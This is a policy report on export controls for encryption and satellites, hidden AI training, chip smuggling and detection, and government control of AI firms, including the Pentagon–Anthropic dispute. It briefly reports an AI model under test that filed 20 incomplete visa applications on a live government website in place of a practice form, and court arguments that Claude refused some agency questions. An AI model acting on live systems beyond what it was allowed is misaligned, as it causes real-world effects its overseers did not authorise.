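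Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which combined RSA with strong conventional encryption. Somebody posted it on the Internet in June 1991, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors began an investigation in 1993 (Weise, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, Associated Press, 1996). Zimmermann maintained that he had not posted the program himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors announced that they would not charge him and gave no reason. One of them, William Keane, warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export" (McCullagh, *Re*, 1996).

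Zimmermann faced the threat of prison for about three years, but the program stayed in circulation. The rules also exempted printed books, so the source code of a newer version was published in print. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned it and put it online from Norway, outside American jurisdiction.

Meanwhile the government tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government keep a spare key for authorised wiretaps. Nearly every written comment opposed it. The government adopted the standard in 1994 anyway, but it was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government wanted it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a product to which the US government held a key.

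In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It was now legally a dual-use product, but exporters still needed a licence for most strong software, and posting software on the Internet still counted as exporting it unless the poster kept foreigners from getting it. The rules changed more in January 2000, when companies were allowed to export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries, usually after a single government review. By then Internet commerce depended on encryption, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

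### What the courts did and did not decide

Two court decisions on computer code as speech were narrower than popular accounts often suggest, and one no longer has legal force. Those accounts credit the decisions with ending the controls by establishing that code is speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence for his paper, his source code and his written instructions. After he sued, it conceded that he could publish the paper without one. A federal trial judge ruled for him in 1996, and again in 1997 after the Commerce Department took over licensing. She suspended her 1997 order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

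In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld her judgment by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers read and write source code to express scientific ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it happens. It held the restraint unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and no court could review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, and that most people who export it want to use it, not discuss it.

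The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. It took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, or on how strict a test a better-drafted rule would have to pass. It also noted that the government had not argued that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country, the argument that had won a temporary order against *The Progressive*.

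In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion, so that opinion is not binding precedent. The rehearing never took place, because the rules changed a few months later. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

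Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, and that courts should consider what code does when they judge a regulation. They left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Junger could challenge the new version at all.

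A third case went the other way. In 1996 a judge in Washington, D.C., rejected an engineer's challenge to a State Department ruling that he needed a licence to export encryption code on a floppy disk, though he could export the same code in a printed book without one. The Supreme Court has never settled the matter, so the constitutional limits on licensing AI software are also uncertain.

### Satellites go back on the list

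Between 1992 and 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites in stages from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. At the time, American firms were sending satellites to China for launch on its cheap Long March rockets. Two of those launches failed, in January 1995 and February 1996. The second rocket hit a hillside near a village and killed several people. Engineers from the American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, discussed the causes with the Chinese without the State Department licences that the government said they needed.

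A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that this advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and might help China's missiles. Some independent specialists thought the committee exaggerated. Congress had already returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list in the defence act of October 1998, effective 15 March 1999. Nobody went to prison, but Loral later paid a civil penalty of $14 million, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to one of $32 million.

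The new rule also covered American parts in foreign satellites. If a European satellite contained a single part from the munitions list, its owner needed US permission to send it to another country, including for launch. Canada moved the contract for the body of its Radarsat-2 satellite from an American company to an Italian one after trouble over export licences.

The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed communications satellites without parts from the American munitions list. It marketed them as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations that govern the list. A Long March rocket launched one of them in April 2005, and others followed. But some of the parts turned out to be controlled. In 2013 an American electronics supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to an $8 million penalty for exporting parts without the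 right licences, including some used in these satellites. Thales Alenia then dropped the product line.

### How much business did America lose?

American manufacturers clearly lost market share, but estimates of the loss vary widely. One often-repeated estimate is that their share of the commercial satellite market fell from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to about 50 per cent a few years later. Another is that it fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Estimates depend on whether they count contracts, launches or revenue, and whether they include the large fleets of small telephone satellites that American firms built in the late 1990s. Customers ordered few such fleets in the following years, and orders for large satellites also fell sharply after the telecommunications boom ended. European firms were improving as well, and some of the loss would have happened under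 any export rule.

Surveys of companies produced smaller numbers. A 2007 Air Force survey put lost foreign sales at about $590 million a year. A 2014 Commerce Department survey found losses of $1 billion to $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Even these estimates may be too high, since the companies were estimating sales they never made and wanted looser rules. But the estimates also leave out customers who never asked an American firm for a price.

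In the defence act signed in January 2013, Congress gave the President back the power to move satellites off the munitions list. Most commercial communications satellites and many parts moved to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, while military and more sensitive satellites stayed where they were. The act kept the ban on exports to China, including exports for launch there. It is hard to tell whether the change restored American sales, because SpaceX has since built thousands of satellites for its own use, which distorts every count.

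### Whom did the controls delay?

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded, after talks with senior officials, that one of the two main purposes of the encryption controls was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. Defenders of the controls never claimed that they would work forever. The controls did cause some delay. Companies that did not want to maintain two versions of a product often sold the one with weak encryption everywhere, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Some opponents conceded at the time that government policy had held back widespread encryption for about twenty years.

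The delay probably affected careless targets more than serious rivals. The Soviet Union and China had their own cryptographers, and anyone who cared enough could download PGP. The NSA may have learned a great deal from criminals, companies and small governments that relied on ordinary products, but the evidence is secret. Ordinary users were less safe in the meantime. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring export-grade encryption, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use it.

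The case for the satellite controls is stronger. No Western-built communications satellite flew on a Chinese rocket between mid-1999 and April 2005, so China lost customers and regular contact with Western engineers. The first of China's own large communications satellites failed in orbit in 2006, and the second, which it had sold to Nigeria, failed in 2008. But China already had the launch advice that had alarmed Congress before the rule changed, and its Long March rockets went from late 1996 to 2009 without a failed launch. The ban also gave China a stronger reason to build its own satellites.

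Within days of reaching the Internet, strong encryption could no longer be withdrawn. A large, experienced European manufacturer needed about six years to offer China a way around the US satellite rules, and even then it depended on some American parts. AI model weights are like encryption in that anyone who has them can copy them, while the chips used to train AI models are, like satellites, hard to make. The difficulty of building satellites was not enough to protect the US control, though, because the United States applied it without European agreement, which it had at least obtained for centrifuge secrecy.

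## Could advanced AI be built in hiding?

A state could probably hide a data centre large enough to train a model as good as the best models from a couple of years ago. Matching the newest models in secret would be much harder, because the sites that train them can use as much electricity as a large city, and only a few companies can make the chips. A private group has less reason to try, since it can download models that companies have given away. All of this depends on how quickly training gets cheaper, which researchers can only estimate roughly.

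### Which inputs could a government withhold?

Training an advanced model takes chips, electricity, a building, skilled staff, algorithms and data. The result is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Chips are the best chokepoint because so few suppliers make them that governments can watch or withhold the supply. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce an agreement on AI, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The study concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Ordinary workshops eventually learned to make centrifuge parts, but nothing like that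 has happened with these chips. Finished chips are much harder to control, because they are small and dealers can resell them.

Power limits only the largest projects. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws 10 to 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Buildings are even less of an obstacle. xAI said it had turned a disused factory in Memphis into a working site with 100,000 chips in 122 days.

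Skilled staff are scarce, but a project doesn't need many of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 people in its report on DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 65,000. Some of what these people know is tacit. While Meta was training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers learn to keep such a system running through practice, and they take the skill with them when they change jobs. A state with a large technology industry already has such people, but a cult would struggle to recruit them, as Aum Shinrikyo struggled to find a good bacteriologist.

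Governments can do little to control algorithms. The basic methods are published, and although the leading companies now publish less, a secret method may not stay secret when several groups are working on the same problem, as GCHQ found with encryption. Much of the data is public too. In 2024 the company Hugging Face published a cleaned collection of web text containing about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), roughly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The material that companies pay experts to write is harder to get, but a developer can replace some of it with the output of a rival's model. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

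### Theft, leaks and open weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to steal such a file and concludes that protecting it from the most capable states would take years of further investment. Insiders are a risk, as they were at Los Alamos. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software for the benefit of China. He did not take model weights, but he copied files for about a year before Google noticed.

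Weights can also leak without spying. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

A thief who steals a model's weights can skip the training. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the bomb but still had to wait for plutonium, whereas a stolen model works once loaded onto suitable chips. One or two servers can run a single copy, though running thousands at once takes a data centre. Stealing a model does not enable the thief to build the next one, so the stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

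American export law no longer specifically covers AI model weights. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed this control in November 2026. Stealing weights is still a crime under other laws.

Companies also give weights away. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. A year earlier it had put the lag at about a year. The two estimates used different methods, and both rely on benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned for them. But even with a year's lag, a private group can download for free a model that would take thousands of chips to train.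 A new law could stop companies from publishing their next models, but it could not take back the ones people have already downloaded.

### How long would a training run take?

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

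The length of a run is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each second. An H100 can in principle do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40 per cent use, each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1,000 chips therefore takes 10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. The fourth column of the table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model two years later if efficiency tripled every year.

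| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Same ability two years later | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 7.9 years | 321 days | 396 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 289 days | 32 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 days | 8 hours | 145 days |

The assumption of 40 per cent is realistic for an experienced company. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's published figures imply about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each of its chips, a restricted version of the H100. A less experienced team would do worse. The power figures allow 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and Koopmanschap and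 Barten round to one kilowatt each.

These times cover only one successful run, and a developer must run many experiments first. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for work other than the final training of its released models. DeepSeek said that its published training cost excluded earlier research. A hidden project would need either more chips than the table suggests or someone else's results to copy.

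The assumption about efficiency has the largest effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency would improve 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The run that took 1,000 chips 289 days would then take them between 10 and 88 days two years later.

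DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It was released 21 months after the original GPT-4 and matched or beat it on most tests, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. That implies training efficiency improved by at least 2.8 times a year, though one pair of models is weak evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs. If this is right, a small hidden project would benefit less than the table suggests.

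Suppose a government wants to stop anyone from secretly building AI as capable as a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025. With training efficiency tripling each year, a run that needed 100,000 H100s for 145 days would need about 11,000 of them two years later. Scher and Thiergart add that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so a project with the newest chips could use about 6 megawatts instead of 140. The leading companies would have better models by then, which would reassure a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but not one that considers the 2025 level dangerous in itself.

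### How many chips have been smuggled?

The United States has required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, argued that smuggling was predictable because American chips are better and more plentiful than the ones Chinese buyers can get legally, and because earlier smuggling of American technology had rarely led to punishment. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

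Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a larger total for a longer period. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to sell. The two results roughly agree, but both are uncertain. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the first count, and one of those rests on press reports about Megaspeed,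 a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers also assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, which is mostly a guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion.

The prosecutions of 2025 were fairly small. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty that October in a case that involved 1,776 H100s by Epoch AI's count. Another case, in Florida, involved 400 chips of an older type.

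In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, but not the company itself, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. By Epoch AI's count, the servers held about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of some 141,000 H100s. Nobody has alleged that they all reached a single buyer, but if they had, that buyer could have completed a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 103 days.

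One of the three, broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment says he helped stage dummy servers for an American inspector after the real ones had gone to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the company's co-founder has not pleaded guilty and that a sales manager is a fugitive. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

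The controls still have some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. But reselling them inside China is not a crime, so American law reaches the brokers but rarely the buyers. Khan's customers were also beyond its reach, but they had to wait years for a few thousand centrifuges.

### The export rules at the end of 2026

Until November 2026, the rules on renting chips were much looser than those on buying them. The US government had advised that a company providing computing power over the Internet was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia full of chips that it could not import.

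A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that work together count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. According to Holland & Knight, if a foreign data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes the exporter knows that it will exceed the limit for such companies.

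The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is strict by today's standards. If efficiency tripled each year, then two years later those chips could train an equally capable model in about 43 days, and the government would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection.

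The rule also requires licences for sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Before that, exports to about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for some preapproved buyers. WilmerHale questions whether the government has the legal power to regulate rented computing, since officials had earlier asked Congress for a law granting that power.

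By December, leaders in Congress had agreed to attach three bills on further controls to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track where their most advanced chips are and report suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A committee version from March would let the Commerce Department rely on periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections work only if they come at random or with very short notice. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case support her objection.

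### What could outsiders detect?

Chip records give the broadest picture. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That million is a very loose upper limit on the number of chips at the largest hidden site, and is ten times the number needed to train a model like Grok 4 in 145 days. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites.

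Satellite images can reveal big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study of a program for recognising data centres in images, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test.

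Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses a large and steady amount of power, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could check one by one. If the threshold were lowered to 100 kilowatts, they would have to sort through millions of ordinary businesses. Scher and Thiergart note that a state might also generate its own power, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

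Aircraft can photograph a site in more detail than satellites but need permission to fly over it. In spring 2025 an environmental law group photographed xAI's first Memphis site from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. The group could do this because the airspace was open, and a government hiding a project would close it.

People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden AI site. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and think governments could have these methods working within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, whose records could point to an undeclared site. Nobody has quantified how well any of these methods would work. Defectors and informants exposed Biopreparat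 and Khan's network, but only after years, and a small AI site employs far fewer people who might talk.

Outsiders would also have little time to detect a run. At the illustrative 20 per cent yearly chance of discovery used earlier for nuclear programmes, they would catch a 145-day run less than one time in ten. They would have a better chance of noticing the purchases and construction beforehand.

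Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the builder is actively hiding it, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say this part of their study is very uncertain.

A builder may not need a hidden site, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as one running a model for customers. Detecting forbidden work at a known site requires inspectors inside, measurements of power and network traffic, or a way to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Baker and colleagues also propose checking the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of such measures could work, because inspectors can insist on switching off any chips they cannot verify. But they assume that the host government lets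 inspectors in and that the measures work as designed, and some of the measures are still being developed.

### Who could do it?

A rich private group could afford to train a large model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would have cost $14 million to $21 million at the $2 to $3 an hour that was common in 2025. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that. But the rental company would see a single customer using a thousand chips for most of a year, and the group would still need skilled engineers. Adapting an open-weight model would be much easier, and it can take so few chips that none of the physical detection methods would reveal it, so controls on data centres would do little to stop such a group.

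A company that moves abroad usually has no need to hide, because the work is legal where it goes. Chinese developers have rented computing power in Southeast Asia for this reason. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some of them leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia. American officials have influence over this work only because it depends on American technology. They would lose that influence if buyers found good enough chips elsewhere, as satellite customers eventually found European suppliers. The host countries could learn more about this work if they wanted to. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and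 power use.

States have the best chance of building advanced AI in hiding. A government can supply the electricity, close the airspace, punish people who talk and use chips it already owns. Getting chips would still be a serious obstacle for a poor or isolated country, but China has more than a million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, plus whatever was smuggled in. China has no obligation to other countries to limit its training runs, so it has no violation to hide unless it signs an agreement.

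If it did sign one, inspectors would have to find the chips that every member already had. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once an agreement tracks all new chips from the factory, inspectors only need to search for hidden chips made earlier. Old chips break down and become outdated, but better algorithms keep them useful for longer. Each year of untracked production adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

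## What would military or intelligence control do to AI development?

Military or intelligence control would probably make the best AI models harder to steal and give a government a quick way to stop work on them. It would also give very few people control of a powerful technology and make its failures harder for outsiders to see. As far as public reports show, no government had taken over a leading AI developer by December 2026. The United States had excluded one company from military work and collected voluntary promises from it and five others, while China had pressured AI firms and their staff.

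### From a Manhattan Project to a minority stake

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people. The commission wanted Congress to pay private AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give their suppliers top priority. It did not ask for a government laboratory like Los Alamos.

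Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a fuller version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would join a government project more or less voluntarily, and that their core researchers would move to a secure facility. One of his main reasons was that no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might centralize AGI development without buying out any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and direct where essential supplies go. A project that took most of the advanced chips would leave nobody else able to train a frontier model, even without a ban. Groves tried something similar with uranium, but the Soviet Union got round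 him by finding its own ore, which would not be possible with chips.

Lawyers dispute whether a president could go that far without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

Partial control, which some writers call soft nationalization, would leave the companies in private hands while the government added requirements as it grew more worried. It might start by asking for reports on large training runs and stationing an official inside each company. Later it might vet staff, approve customers and appoint directors. A company that needed permission to hire a researcher, train a model and sign a customer would make few decisions on its own, even if no single step looked like a takeover. Partial control seems more likely than full nationalization. The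 army built most of the atomic industry from nothing, but a government would have to take today's AI from some of the world's most valuable companies, and at Google and Meta it would have to separate AI from the rest of the business.

Public ownership changes who appoints the managers and who gets the profits, and it need not involve the armed forces. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government should build its own AI systems to depend less on a few contractors. California plans a smaller public computing service called CalCompute. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a panel advising the state's governor wants to fund it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. A government can also own part of a company and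 barely control it. In 2025 the United States took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat.

The Atomic Energy Commission's record is a reason not to expect too much from civilian ownership. The commission was a civilian body that owned nearly everything in its field, but it kept most of the army's secrecy.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American company Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models for classified military systems when it fell out with the Pentagon over terms. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal,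 or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the disagreement was more about who should decide how the military could use Claude than about what the military would do with it.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also labelled the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

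| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful and permanently blocked | 25 September 2026: upheld by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |

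In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim." But according to MeriTalk, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The appeals court majority saw the same events differently, finding it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model which refused orders during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

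The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes this reasoning in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), pointing out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any software supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, and that the judges treated this as a harmless error.

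The war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, probably helped the government. In April the same court had refused to suspend the ban while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts supervise the military's AI supplies during a conflict.

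On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

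If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to punish any supplier that sets conditions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that officials could now use a law meant for hostile or compromised suppliers against American firms whose restrictions hinder the military. Some in Congress want to prevent this. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an attendee's account of the California hearing, mentions a clause in a defence bill that would forbid applying this designation to a domestic company that declines contract terms.

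When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it gave up Claude but gained no control over how the company trains its models. Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors can use Claude in their other work. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. After 1946 an American company had to work for the government if it wanted to work on nuclear material, whereas a frontier AI company can lose its military business and still sell to everyone else.

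### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, among the other members.

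When it was announced, the Force had only two tasks, although the choice of an intelligence chief suggests intelligence control. It was to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), send the president recommendations within 120 days, by early February 2027. The announcement gave it no power to license a model, inspect a company or stop a training run. Some members lead agencies that can investigate or prosecute companies, but those agencies already had these powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Democrats in Congress called the Force no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

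Since then the Force has mostly issued demands and set up committees. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after failing to load the practice form it was supposed to use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the Force said developers must report such incidents immediately. It put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process, so a Pentagon official will influence what companies tell the government. The National Security Agency and two civilian agencies then published voluntary advice on handling incidents. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. At that point it was still considering whether to make reporting compulsory.

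On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Anthropic was one of the six, although the Pentagon was still fighting it in court.

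### China's hold on its AI staff

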